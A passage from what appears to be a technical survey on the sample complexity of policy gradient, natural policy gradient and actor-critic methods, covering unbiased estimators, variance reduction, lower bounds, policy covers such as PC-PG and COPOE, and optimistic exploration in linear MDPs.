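With probability $\gamma^j$, the second phase is still running $j$ steps after it starts, so in expectation each reward is weighted by its discount factor and the estimate $\hat Q$ is unbiased. The two phases together take at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average.

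Random stopping adds noise even when the policy and the environment are deterministic. In the two-state problem with $\gamma=0.8$, "always R" earns 1 at every step from the right-hand state, so the action value is 5. But $\hat Q$ is the number of steps before the run ends, which has a standard deviation of 4.5. At $\gamma=0.99$, the action value is 100 and the standard deviation is 99.5.

NPG needs advantages instead of action values, so the sampler also flips a fair coin. On heads, it plays the kept action and returns twice the sum of rewards. On tails, it plays a new action drawn from the policy and returns minus twice the sum. The estimates average to $Q-V$, but they are noisier. For example, the advantage of R under "always R" is zero, but its estimates have a standard deviation of 13.4.

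An inner loop then solves the regression. For Q-NPG it starts at $w=0$ and takes one step per sample:

$$w\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}\Big(w-2\alpha\,\big(w\cdot\phi_{s,a}-\hat Q\big)\,\phi_{s,a}\Big),$$

where the projection keeps $\|w\|\le W$. The average step is a step along the exact gradient of the loss, because the pair comes from the training distribution and $\hat Q$ is unbiased. After $N$ samples, the algorithm averages the $N$ weight vectors and uses the result for one policy update.

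### The 2019 count

A standard theorem covers averaged stochastic gradient steps on any convex function. If the gradients have length at most $G$ and the weights stay in a ball of radius $W$, the excess risk is at most $GW/\sqrt N$. With $G=2B(BW+\frac{1}{1-\gamma})$, where $B$ bounds the length of the features, this gives

$$\epsilon_{\rm stat}\le\frac{2BW\big(BW+\frac1{1-\gamma}\big)}{\sqrt N}.$$

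The value of $G$ relies on $\hat Q$ being at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. This is true of its mean, but a single estimate has no upper limit because a run can be arbitrarily long. Correcting this adds only a constant factor, since the theorem needs only a bound on the mean squared length of the gradient estimate, and the mean of $\hat Q^2$ is at most $2/(1-\gamma)^2$.

More samples do not affect the optimisation term of the Q-NPG bound. Since $BW+\frac1{1-\gamma}\le\frac{BW+1}{1-\gamma}$, the estimation term is at most

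$$2\sqrt{\frac{2BW(BW+1)\,\kappa\,|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\sqrt N}},$$

which shrinks like $1/N^{1/4}$. Requiring each of the two terms to be at most $\epsilon/2$ gives the number of updates and the number of samples per update:

$$T=\frac{8B^2W^2\log|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2},\qquad N=\frac{1024\,\kappa^2|\mathcal A|^2B^2W^2(BW+1)^2}{(1-\gamma)^8\epsilon^4}.$$

Each sample takes up to $2/(1-\gamma)$ environment steps, so the total $2NT/(1-\gamma)$ is of order

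$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{11}\,\epsilon^6}.$$

The exponent 11 applies when $W$ is constant. Since action values can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$, the weights often have to grow with the horizon. If $W$ is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same formulas give a total of order $1/\big((1-\gamma)^{17}\epsilon^6\big)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, two actions, $\kappa=1$, $BW=10$ (so that predictions can reach the largest possible value) and $\epsilon=1$, the formulas give about 55,000 updates with $5.0\times10^{15}$ samples each, or $5.5\times10^{21}$ environment steps in total.

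### Where the analysis loses samples

Most of the excess comes from the inner loop. The $1/\sqrt N$ theorem holds for every convex function, but least squares is especially easy, and its excess risk falls like $d/N$ if the features are well conditioned, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. The estimation term then shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ instead of $1/N^{1/4}$, so $N$ of order $1/\epsilon^2$ is enough and the total falls to order $1/\epsilon^4$.

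The outer loop accounts for another factor of $1/\epsilon$. Because the regret lemma allows arbitrary update directions, it requires the number of updates $T$ to be of order $1/\epsilon^2$. If the directions are accurate and the policy class is well behaved, order $1/\epsilon$ updates can suffice.

The last loss comes from how the proof treats noise. In the regret lemma, the estimation part of the error $\mathrm{err}_t$ is the average of $(w_\star^{(t)}-w^{(t)})\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi^{(t)}$ over the comparator's data. Given the current policy, only $w^{(t)}$ is random, so if its mean is $w_\star^{(t)}$, this part has mean zero however noisy each direction is. The 2019 proof instead takes the square root of a mean squared error, as if the noise pushed the policy the wrong way at every update. An error of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal probability has a root mean square of 0.1, but its average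 over 10,000 independent updates is typically about 0.001.

For unbiased directions whose mean squared length is at most $M^2$, the lemma gives

$$\text{average gap}\le\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\beta\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}+\text{floor},$$

with no separate term for estimation error. A fixed number of samples per update would then be enough, for a total of order $1/\epsilon^2$. The obstacle is that a short inner loop started from zero gives a biased estimate of $w_\star^{(t)}$.

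### Plain gradients

Plain policy gradient doesn't require solving a regression. It runs the current policy with the same random stopping rule and multiplies each reward by the sum of the score vectors up to that point. The sum of these products is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini et al., 2026) shows that the variance of this estimate is at most $8c^2/(1-\gamma)^3$ if rewards have size at most 1 and the mean squared length of the score is at most $c^2$ in every state.

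Reducing the gradient norm to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ updates. Each update averages about $1/\epsilon^2$ runs to keep the noise no larger than the gradient, for a total of $1/\epsilon^4$ runs. For Fisher-non-degenerate policies, gradient domination bounds the gap above the floor by $C=G/\mu$ times the gradient norm, where $G$ now bounds the length of the score and $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. In 2020, Liu and colleagues used this bound to show that on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ runs also suffice to reduce the gap to $\epsilon$.

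Using domination only at the end is wasteful, because it holds at every update. Let $x_t$ be the expected gap above the floor, $L$ the smoothness constant of the objective and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the gradient estimate from one run. For step sizes up to $1/L$,

$$x_{t+1}\le x_t-\frac{\eta}{2C^2}\,x_t^2+\frac{L\sigma^2}{2}\,\eta^2.$$

The progress and the noise balance when the gap is $x=C\sigma\sqrt{L\eta}$, so reaching a gap of $\epsilon$ requires a step size proportional to $\epsilon^2$. Reducing the gap from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ then takes about $2C^2/(\eta\epsilon)$ updates, which is of order $1/\epsilon^3$. Each update uses one run, so the number of runs is of the same order. Rui Yuan and colleagues proved a rate of $1/\epsilon^3$ for plain gradients.

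### Variance reduction and importance weights

Consecutive policies differ little, so an algorithm can reuse its last gradient estimate and estimate only the change. With estimates $\hat g$ of the two gradients from the same run, the update is

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+\hat g(\theta_{t+1})-\hat g(\theta_t).$$

The noise in the difference is proportional to the distance between the two policies. Because errors accumulate, the algorithm occasionally makes a new gradient estimate from a large batch of about $1/\epsilon^2$ runs. If it does this once every $1/\epsilon^2$ updates on average, it uses about two runs per update. The accumulated noise stays below $\epsilon$ for step sizes of order $\epsilon$, and the gradient norm falls to $\epsilon$ after about $1/\epsilon^3$ updates. The total is therefore about $1/\epsilon^3$ runs, compared with $1/\epsilon^4$ for plain gradients.

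In reinforcement learning the two policies generate different data, so the algorithm has to reweight a run from one policy by the ratio of the run's probabilities under the two. The variance of these importance weights can be infinite. Paczolay and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision and a Gaussian policy with a fixed mean. If the data come from a policy with standard deviation 1, the variance of the weights is 0.11 for a target policy with standard deviation 1.2, 2.6 at 1.4, and infinite at $\sqrt2$ and above. The ratios multiply along a run, so at 1.2 the variance grows from 0.11 for one decision to about 47,000 for 100 decisions.

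Most analyses of variance-reduced policy gradients assume a bound on this variance. Ding, Zhang and Lavaei needed this assumption for their momentum method, whose $1/\epsilon^3$ guarantee for the gap has the same power of $1/\epsilon$ as Rui Yuan and colleagues' result without momentum. Paczolay and colleagues avoid the assumption with defensive sampling. Their algorithm keeps the previous policy, so it can flip a coin to decide whether to run that policy or the current one. It then divides a run's probability under the target policy by its average probability under both. The resulting weights never exceed 2, and their variance is at most 1.

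Their guarantee covers only stationary points, and they leave the gap to the optimal policy to future work. It requires score vectors with bounded norm, which generally excludes the Gaussian policies in their example.

Second derivatives can also replace the importance weights. The difference between two gradients equals the average Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) on the line segment between the two parameter vectors, times the change in parameters. The algorithm picks a random point on that segment, runs the policy with those parameters and estimates this product, which takes about as much computation as estimating a gradient. Fatkhullin, Barakat and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to reduce the number of samples needed to order $1/\epsilon^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. Their method without second derivatives or importance weights needs order $1/\epsilon^{2.5}$.

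For updates of a prescribed length $\eta_t$, a short calculation shows where $1/\epsilon^2$ comes from. If the gradient estimate has error $e_t$, then

$$x_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac{\eta_t}{C}\Big)x_t+2\eta_te_t+\frac{L\eta_t^2}{2},$$

so the gap settles at about $2C$ times the error of the estimate. With update lengths proportional to $1/t$, the policies change so slowly that the estimate can in effect average over all the runs so far. Its error then falls like $1/\sqrt t$, and so does the gap. Feng and colleagues carry the technique over to NPG, with an inner loop of stochastic gradient steps for the natural direction, and also obtain $1/\epsilon^2$.

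### Natural gradients with an unbiased inner loop

The 2020 analysis of NPG by Liu and colleagues uses on the order of $1/\epsilon$ updates. Under Fisher non-degeneracy, the natural direction is at most $1/\mu$ times as long as the gradient, and the average squared gradient norm over $T$ updates falls like $1/T$. The direction-length term in the regret lemma therefore shrinks at a constant step size. But the bound also includes the root-mean-square error of each direction, which falls like $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ samples per update, so $N$ must be of order $1/\epsilon^2$ and the total is of order $1/\epsilon^3$ samples.

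Mondal and Aggarwal reduce the total to $1/\epsilon^2$ by separating bias from noise. The gradient of a least-squares loss is linear in the weights, so the mean of the noisy inner loop follows exactly the path that gradient descent would take without noise. Noise-free descent converges exponentially, and the bias of the resulting direction is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt\mu\,(1-\gamma)^2}\exp\Big(-\frac{\mu N}{40\,G^2}\Big).$$

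The mean squared error still falls only as $1/N$, but it enters the bound without a square root, so $N$ and $T$ can both be of order $1/\epsilon$. The inner loop uses an accelerated form of stochastic gradient descent, which also draws on earlier gradients. Mondal and Aggarwal explain that ordinary stochastic gradient descent could achieve a similar bias, but under existing results the algorithm would need to know the visitation distribution to set the learning rate.

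Their theorem gives a sample complexity of order $1/\big((1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2\big)$. The bounds on the individual terms imply a slightly better result for small $\epsilon$, where $T$ of order $1/\big((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon\big)$ and $N$ of order $1/\big((1-\gamma)\epsilon\big)$ suffice. This gives $1/\big((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2\big)$ calls to the sampler. Counting environment steps instead adds one more power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the sixth power is sufficient under either count.

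The rate leaves out a strong dependence on $\mu$. For small $\mu$, $T$ grows like $1/\mu^2$ and $N$ like $d/\mu^3$, so halving $\mu$ multiplies the total number of samples by 32. With $G=1$ and $\mu=0.04$, each further reduction of the bias bound by a factor of $e$ takes 1,000 more inner steps.

For log-linear policies, geometrically growing step sizes make the number of updates only logarithmic in $1/\epsilon$. With so few updates, noise doesn't average out, so each regression has to be accurate on its own, which takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples with the faster least-squares rate. Barua and Khodadadian list the resulting bounds, due to Rui Yuan and colleagues, as $1/\big((1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\big)$ for NPG and $1/\big((1-\gamma)^7\epsilon^2\big)$ for Q-NPG, up to logarithmic factors.

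### Actor-critics that update at every step

The methods above keep the policy fixed while they collect the data for an update. In a single-loop actor-critic, the actor and the critic both change after every sample, as they do in many practical implementations, so the critic always estimates the values of a policy that has already changed.

*Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Single-Loop (Natural) Actor-Critic with Compatible Function Approximation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) analyses a critic that is linear in the score function. The critic's weights are then the natural gradient, so the actor adds them to its parameters. This choice also removes the critic's approximation error from the error floor, leaving only the square root of the actor's error. However, the critic's features change with every update, and much of the proof bounds how far the critic lags behind. For average-reward problems with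 data from one continuous run, the natural actor-critic needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound for a single-loop natural actor-critic was $1/\epsilon^6$, for the tabular case.

Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, reach a sample complexity of $1/\epsilon^2$ for the tabular softmax, compared with $1/\epsilon^3$ in 2025. They leave the actor unchanged and reduce the noise in the critic, which they identify as the bottleneck. The critic uses the recursive correction from variance reduction and draws its sample at random from a buffer that holds a fixed fraction of all past data, so memory use grows with the length of the run. With both changes, the actor and critic step sizes can shrink like $k^{-1/2}$ instead of $k^{-2/3}$, where $k$ is the number of updates.

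This rate is optimal in $\epsilon$ but may not be optimal in the other problem parameters. The proof uses Mei and colleagues' domination inequality, whose constant can be extremely small, as it is on the chain constructed by Li and colleagues.

Kumar and colleagues also assume that the critic's expected update always reduces its error at a minimum rate $\lambda$, for every policy and every positive weighting of the state-action pairs. This assumption is too strong. In a counterexample with one action and $\gamma=0.9$, state 1 leads to state 2 and state 2 leads to itself. If the critic's errors are 0.45 and 1 and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the quantity that the assumption requires to be positive is −0.17. The condition holds when the weights are the current policy's visitation distribution and are all positive, but the buffer also contains data from earlier policies.

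### The rates side by side

Sample counts from different papers are comparable only after conversion. Papers on plain policy gradients usually count runs, which last $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. Some actor-critic papers call a policy $\epsilon$-stationary when the *squared* gradient norm is below $\epsilon$, so their $1/\epsilon^2$ is equivalent to $1/\epsilon^4$ when the norm itself must be below $\epsilon$.

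The guarantees also differ in which policy they cover. A bound on the average gap applies to a policy picked at random from the run. A bound on the best policy covers the best one in the run, but finding it takes further evaluation. A last-iterate bound applies to the final policy.

In the table, "FND" stands for Fisher non-degeneracy together with bounded, Lipschitz scores. A dash means the published comparisons or summaries give the rate in $\epsilon$ alone. The table omits logarithmic factors.

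| Method | Policy class and assumptions | Power of $1/\epsilon$ | Power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Guarantee for | One sample is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG and Q-NPG, Agarwal and colleagues | smooth or log-linear, finite $\kappa$ | 6 | 11 | best policy | an environment step |
| Plain gradient, Liu and colleagues | FND | 4 | – | average | a run |
| Plain gradient, Rui Yuan and colleagues | FND | 3 | – | best policy | a run |
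| Momentum, Ding, Zhang and Lavaei | FND, bounded importance weights | 3 | – | average | a run |
| NPG, Liu and colleagues | FND | 3 | – | average | a run |
| Second-order momentum, Fatkhullin and colleagues | FND, second derivatives | 2 | – | last policy | a run |
| NPG with second-order momentum, Feng and colleagues | FND, second derivatives | 2 | – | last policy | a run |
| Accelerated NPG, Mondal and Aggarwal | FND | 2 | 6 | average | an environment step |
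| NPG with growing steps, Rui Yuan and colleagues | log-linear | 2 | 5 (Q-NPG: 7) | last policy | an environment step |
| Single-loop actor-critic, Kumar and colleagues | tabular softmax, exploration condition | 2 | – | last policy | a draw from the visitation distribution |

### A matching lower bound for tabular NPG

In general, no algorithm can use fewer than on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, because telling apart two actions whose average rewards differ by $\epsilon$ takes that many. In November 2026, Barua and Khodadadian proved that the sample count of tabular NPG is close to the smallest possible in its dependence on the number of steps $H$, states $S$ and actions $A$, as well as on $\epsilon$. Their result assumes that the rewards are known and that the algorithm can request a random next state for any state, action and step. The transition probabilities may differ from step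 to step.

Each iteration works backwards from the last step. It estimates the action values at a step from fresh samples and the values already computed for the next step, applies the multiplicative NPG update, and moves one step back. In one version, both the number of samples per entry and the step size double at every iteration. After $T$ iterations the expected gap of the final policy is at most

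$$21\sqrt{\frac{H^3\log(2SA)}{2^{T-1}}},$$

so about $SAH^4/\epsilon^2$ samples suffice, up to a logarithm and a constant. With 100 states, 10 actions, $H=20$ and $\epsilon=1$, this takes 26 iterations and $1.3\times10^{12}$ samples. A version with just two samples per entry and slowly decreasing steps uses 4.4 million iterations and $1.7\times10^{11}$ samples. A single iteration with 8.8 million samples per entry and a very large step needs almost the same total, so for these problems it matters little whether noise averages out within an update or across updates.

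The lower bound of order $SAH^4/\epsilon^2$ holds for any algorithm, including those that choose their queries adaptively. In the hard problems, every action leads with a small probability of order $1/H$ to a state that gives reward 1 at every remaining step. In each ordinary state and at each step, one action may have a probability higher by $2\alpha$. Missing that action lowers the return by about $\alpha H$, and a run includes on the order of $H$ such decisions, so a gap of $\epsilon$ requires detecting differences of size $\alpha=\epsilon/H^2$. Detecting a difference of $\alpha$ in a probability of $1/H$ takes about $1/(H\alpha^2)=H^3/\epsilon^2$ samples. There are about $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, which gives $SAH^4/\epsilon^2$.

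One of the four powers of $H$ arises because the transitions can change from step to step. In discounted problems the transitions stay the same, and Azar, Munos and Kappen proved in 2013 that the minimum number of samples is of order $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2\big)$. Barua and Khodadadian list bounds for sampled mirror descent on discounted problems with powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ between 5 and 8, and only some of these bounds cover the last policy. Their own result also assumes a complete policy class and access to samples from every state, so it involves neither an error floor nor a mismatch between the learner's data and the comparator's.

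### Lower bounds for stationary points

Paczolay and colleagues (October 2026) give lower bounds on the number of queries needed to bring the gradient norm down to $\epsilon$. In the worst case, an algorithm that receives bounded-variance feedback on one policy at a time needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ queries. If it can query two nearby policies with shared randomness, it needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$. These rates match the upper bounds for plain policy gradients and variance-reduced methods, respectively.

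The proof embeds a known hard problem from stochastic optimisation, in which the objective $F(\theta)$ is the average of random functions $f(\theta,Z)$. The policy draws an action from a Gaussian with mean $f(\theta,Z)$ and variance 1, and the first reward is the action minus that mean. Dividing the score by this reward gives exactly $\nabla f(\theta,Z)$, the noisy gradient of the original problem. A second reward makes the expected return equal to $F(\theta)$.

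Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm in this construction sees rewards and scores but not states or actions, so it cannot compute importance weights itself. The rewards also depend directly on the policy parameters. Paczolay and colleagues leave open whether the same bounds hold when the algorithm observes whole runs and the rewards do not depend on the parameters, and what the best possible dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$ is.

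The bounds apply to reaching a small gradient, so they do not limit how fast a method can close the gap to the optimal policy. Fatkhullin and colleagues' first-order method needs $1/\epsilon^{2.5}$ samples to bring the gap within $\epsilon$ of the floor, but $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ to bring the gradient norm down to $\epsilon$. Their second-order method needs $1/\epsilon^2$ and $1/\epsilon^3$, respectively.

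## Starting states and exploration

The sampled bounds for natural policy gradient (NPG) require that the learner can start its runs from a distribution $\nu$ that makes the relative condition number $\kappa$ finite.

A simulator usually lets a run start from any chosen state. A chess program can set up any position, and a physics engine can load any joint angles and velocities. But the construction that guarantees $\kappa\le d$ needs specific state-action pairs, so someone still has to find states with the right features. Outside a simulator, every run begins wherever the environment puts the learner. A robot has to reach a state by its own actions, and a doctor cannot return a patient to an earlier stage of a disease.

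### What a single start state does to κ

Suppose every run starts in one state $s_0$ with a uniformly random first action. The denominator of $\kappa$ then averages $(w\cdot\phi)^2$ over at most $|\mathcal A|$ feature vectors. If there are more features than actions, some direction $w$ is perpendicular to all of these vectors. If the comparator's features have any component in that direction, $\kappa$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

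A weaker condition is enough. Agarwal and colleagues note that the proof only requires the comparator's feature variance to be bounded relative to the current policy's data, which include states beyond $s_0$. But that ratio can be exponentially large. In a combination lock, for example, one of ten actions opens the next level and the other nine lead to a dead end. A uniform policy reaches level $h$ with probability $10^{-h}$, while a policy that knows the combination always reaches it. With one feature per state-action pair, the ratio at level 15 is $10^{15}$, so the excess risk $\epsilon_{\rm stat}$ must be $10^{15}$ times smaller than under perfect coverage for the same bound. The ratio is also exponentially large in the chain whose gradient vanishes.

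### Policy covers

*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) replaces the assumed distribution with one that the algorithm builds. The algorithm, whose name is short for "policy cover–policy gradient", only needs restarts from $s_0$. In each round, it adds one policy to a collection called the cover.

1. For each of the $n$ policies in the cover, estimate the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over its visits. Let $\Sigma_n$ be the sum of these matrices plus $\lambda I$.
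2. Call a pair familiar if $\phi_{s,a}^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}\phi_{s,a}<c$. Every visit to an unfamiliar pair earns a bonus of $1/(1-\gamma)$, as much as the largest possible return without bonuses.
3. Run NPG on the rewards plus bonuses, with the cover as the starting distribution. To draw a start, pick one of the $n$ policies at random, run it from $s_0$ and stop at a random time. In any state with unfamiliar actions, the new policy chooses uniformly among those actions.
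4. Add the resulting policy to the cover.

With one feature per state-action pair, $\phi^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}\phi$ is $1/(\lambda+m)$, where $m$ is the sum of the fractions of time that each of the $n$ policies spends on the pair. The pair therefore stops receiving a bonus once the policies in the cover have visited it often enough.

The guarantee contains no $\kappa$. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the fitted weights and the best weights, both of length at most $W$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every familiar pair satisfies

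$$(\delta\cdot\phi_{s,a})^2\le\big(\phi_{s,a}^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}\phi_{s,a}\big)\big(\delta^\top\Sigma_n\delta\big)\le c\,\big(4\lambda W^2+n\,\epsilon_{\rm stat}\big).$$

The estimation error is therefore small at every familiar pair, whichever policy visits it. PC-PG sets $\lambda=1$ and $c=\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2/(4W^2)$, which makes the first term $\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2$, and collects enough samples to make the second term small.

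Unfamiliar pairs need a different argument, which is that each visit to one adds to $\Sigma_n$ in a direction where it was small, so the number of such visits is limited. Over $M$ rounds, the policies' shares of time on unfamiliar pairs add up to at most $2\mathcal I/c$, where $\mathcal I$ is at most about $d\log M$ for $d$ features of length at most 1. With enough rounds, some policy therefore spends almost no time on unfamiliar pairs and earns almost no bonus. NPG has made that policy competitive in a problem where unfamiliar pairs give the maximum reward, so the comparator would have lost nothing by visiting them. The policy must therefore also perform nearly as well as the comparator on the true rewards.

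For any comparator, the best policy found has a gap of at most

$$4\epsilon+\frac{2\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,\epsilon_{\rm bias}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The number of samples is of order $W^8\mathcal I^3\log|\mathcal A|/\big((1-\gamma)^{15}\epsilon^{11}\big)$, up to logarithms. The eleventh power is the product of $1/\epsilon^3$ rounds, $1/\epsilon^2$ updates per round and $1/\epsilon^6$ samples per update, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the samples by 2,048. (The proof counts a unit share of time on unfamiliar pairs as worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ when the bonus makes it worth $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Correcting this raises the power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ but not that of $1/\epsilon$.)

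### Misspecification under a cover

The transfer error $\epsilon_{\rm bias}$ now measures how poorly the best fit on the cover's data predicts action values on the comparator's states. The bonus is not linear in the features, so PC-PG subtracts it from the regression target and adds it back afterwards. In a linear Markov decision process, the remaining target is the reward plus the expected next value, which is linear in the features whatever the bonus, so the transfer error is zero.

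PC-PG's bound counts model errors only where the comparator visits. Suppose an algorithm groups similar state-action pairs and treats each group as one. The standard bound on the resulting loss is the largest disagreement within any group, divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$. PC-PG's bound instead averages the disagreement over the comparator's visits and multiplies it by $2/(1-\gamma)^3$. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and let every group be exact except one, whose members disagree by 0.1. If the comparator spends 0.1% of its time in that group, the standard bound is 10, the largest possible value, and PC-PG's is 0.2.

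Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues also describe a problem where the features are useless in most of the state space. From $s_0$, action L earns ½ and ends in a harmless loop, while action R leads into a binary tree of depth $H$, whose features are arbitrary and share no coordinates with those on the L branch. PC-PG finds a policy worth at least $\tfrac12-\epsilon$ with polynomially many samples, because it estimates the value of R from the rewards of actual runs. A method that computes the value of R from fitted values inside the tree could badly overestimate it. They therefore expect value-based methods to struggle, but don't prove a lower bound.

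Their experiments replace NPG with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and use neural policies. The test problem has two combination locks with ten actions per level. The first action chooses the lock, each correct step carries a penalty of $1/H$, and the locks end in rewards of 5 and 2. The table shows the share of 20 random seeds on which each method succeeded. The second method adds random network distillation (RND), a popular bonus for unfamiliar observations.

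| Method | $H=2$ | $H=5$ | $H=10$ | $H=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PPO with RND | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| PC-PG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

PPO learns to enter a dead end to avoid the per-step penalties. With the RND bonus, it reaches the end of one lock, but its policy soon becomes nearly deterministic and stops exploring the other lock. PC-PG stores its old policies, which uses more memory but lets it keep starting runs from the states they reached.

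### From the eleventh power to the third

In *Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation*, Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021) reduce the sample count to order $d^3/\big((1-\gamma)^{13}\epsilon^3\big)$ for linear Markov decision processes. Their algorithm, COPOE, keeps the policy cover and makes four changes.

- **A graded bonus.** PC-PG pays nothing for a pair once it is familiar, so its threshold has to shrink with $\epsilon$. COPOE also pays a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}\phi}$ in familiar states, so the threshold can stay fixed.
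- **One-sided errors.** COPOE adds back only half of the bonus that it subtracted before the regression. Its estimates are then too low for the problem with bonuses but still high enough for the original one, which saves a factor of $1/\epsilon$.
- **Fewer problems to solve.** It runs NPG again only when the determinant of $\Sigma_n$ has doubled. With 10 features, $\lambda=10$ and a million rounds, that happens at most about 133 times.
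- **Reused data.** Successive NPG policies differ so little that data from one policy can serve for about $(1-\gamma)\sqrt T$ later updates out of $T$. Over that span, the importance weights stay below 2 with high probability.

The new sample count is the product of the remaining factors. There are about $d$ runs of NPG, each with $1/\big((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon\big)$ rounds of data collection. Each round needs up to $d^2/\big((1-\gamma)^8\epsilon^2\big)$ trajectories of length about $1/(1-\gamma)$.

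The error floor still depends on transfer error. Value-based methods were already known to reach a sample complexity of $1/\epsilon^2$ in linear Markov decision processes, but they reuse data by regressing on their own value estimates. Zanette and colleagues explain that such methods fail when only the transfer error is small. They left open whether one algorithm could reach the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate and still work in that case.

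### Optimism without a cover

Another family of algorithms always starts at the given start state and evaluates each policy optimistically on all past data. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* contains a typical version for problems with $H$ steps. It works backwards from the last step, and at step $h$ it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\phi_{s,a}\cdot\hat v_h+\alpha_h\sqrt{\phi_{s,a}^\top\Gamma_h^{-1}\phi_{s,a}}.$$

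Here $\hat v_h$ comes from regressing the estimated next-step values on the features, $\Gamma_h$ is the identity plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over past visits at step $h$, and the last term is the bonus. The algorithm clips $\hat Q_h$ to the valid range, and NPG uses the clipped estimate to update the policy.

To see why this removes the need for coverage, let $\hat V_h$ be the average of $\hat Q_h$ over the current policy's actions, and let $u_h=\hat Q_h-r_h-\mathbb E[\hat V_{h+1}(s')]$ be the surplus in the estimate. If $\alpha_h$ is large enough, the surplus lies between zero and twice the bonus. Adding and subtracting the estimated value in the performance difference lemma gives, for the current policy $\pi$,

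$$V^{\pi^\star}-V^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\sum_{h,a}\big(\pi^\star-\pi\big)(a\mid s_h)\,\hat Q_h(s_h,a)-\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\sum_hu_h+\mathbb E_{\pi}\sum_hu_h.$$

The multiplicative update controls the first term, as in the regret lemma. The second is an average over the comparator's states, where the learner may have no data, but it is never positive, so it can be dropped. The third is an average over the learner's runs, and it shrinks because every visit reduces the bonus for similar features. Optimism thus moves the estimation error from the comparator's distribution to the learner's.

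Policy optimisation treats each state as a separate choice among actions, and *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) points out that updating each state on its own can explore too little. The paper uses a "dilated" exploration bonus, computed recursively like an action value, so that an action's bonus also reflects the unexplored states it leads to.

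Many of these results bound the regret, the sum of the optimality gaps over $K$ episodes. A regret of order $\sqrt K$ means an average gap of order $1/\sqrt K$, so about $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes suffice for an average gap of $\epsilon$. Choosing $\alpha_h$ is difficult because it must be large enough for every value estimate that could arise. These estimates depend on the policy, which depends on all earlier critics, so the set of possible policies grows during training.

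*A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proved a regret bound of order $K^{3/4}$ over $K$ episodes for linear Markov decision processes whose rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes and are fully revealed after each one. *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2023) improved the bound to order $\sqrt K$ in the same setting, using a short warm-up that explores without rewards and a schedule for updating the bonus. *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization* (2024) removes the warm-up.

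*Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient* (Liu, 2023) reduced the sample count's dependence on the number of features $d$ to $d^2$, the best possible. For discounted problems, *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the first computationally efficient algorithm whose sample count has the optimal power of $1/\epsilon$. The table lists the bounds for linear Markov decision processes up to logarithmic factors, with $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ in the last row.

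| Algorithm | Bound | Power of $1/\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| PC-PG | $W^8d^3/\big((1-\gamma)^{15}\epsilon^{11}\big)$ samples | 11 |
| COPOE | $d^3/\big((1-\gamma)^{13}\epsilon^3\big)$ samples | 3 |
| Optimistic NPG | $d^2/\epsilon^3$ samples | 3 |
| Rate-optimal policy optimisation | regret of order $\sqrt K$ | 2 |
| Discounted algorithm of 2025 | $\big(H^3d^3+H^{7/2}d\log\lvert\mathcal A\rvert\big)/\epsilon^2$ samples | 2 |

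Optimism also changes the policy class, because the bonus is not linear in the features and a softmax policy that accumulates it is no longer log-linear. The algorithm then needs the weights and matrices of its past critics to compute an action's probability. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies explicitly parametrised policies instead.

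Beyond linear models, *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) reaches a sample complexity of $1/\epsilon^2$ with general function approximation. Its algorithm rarely updates the critic and resets the policy whenever it does, which limits how complex the set of possible policies can become. *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (2026) extends optimistic policy optimisation to problems in which each episode has a context that affects the rewards and transitions.

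### Coverage from a pretrained language model

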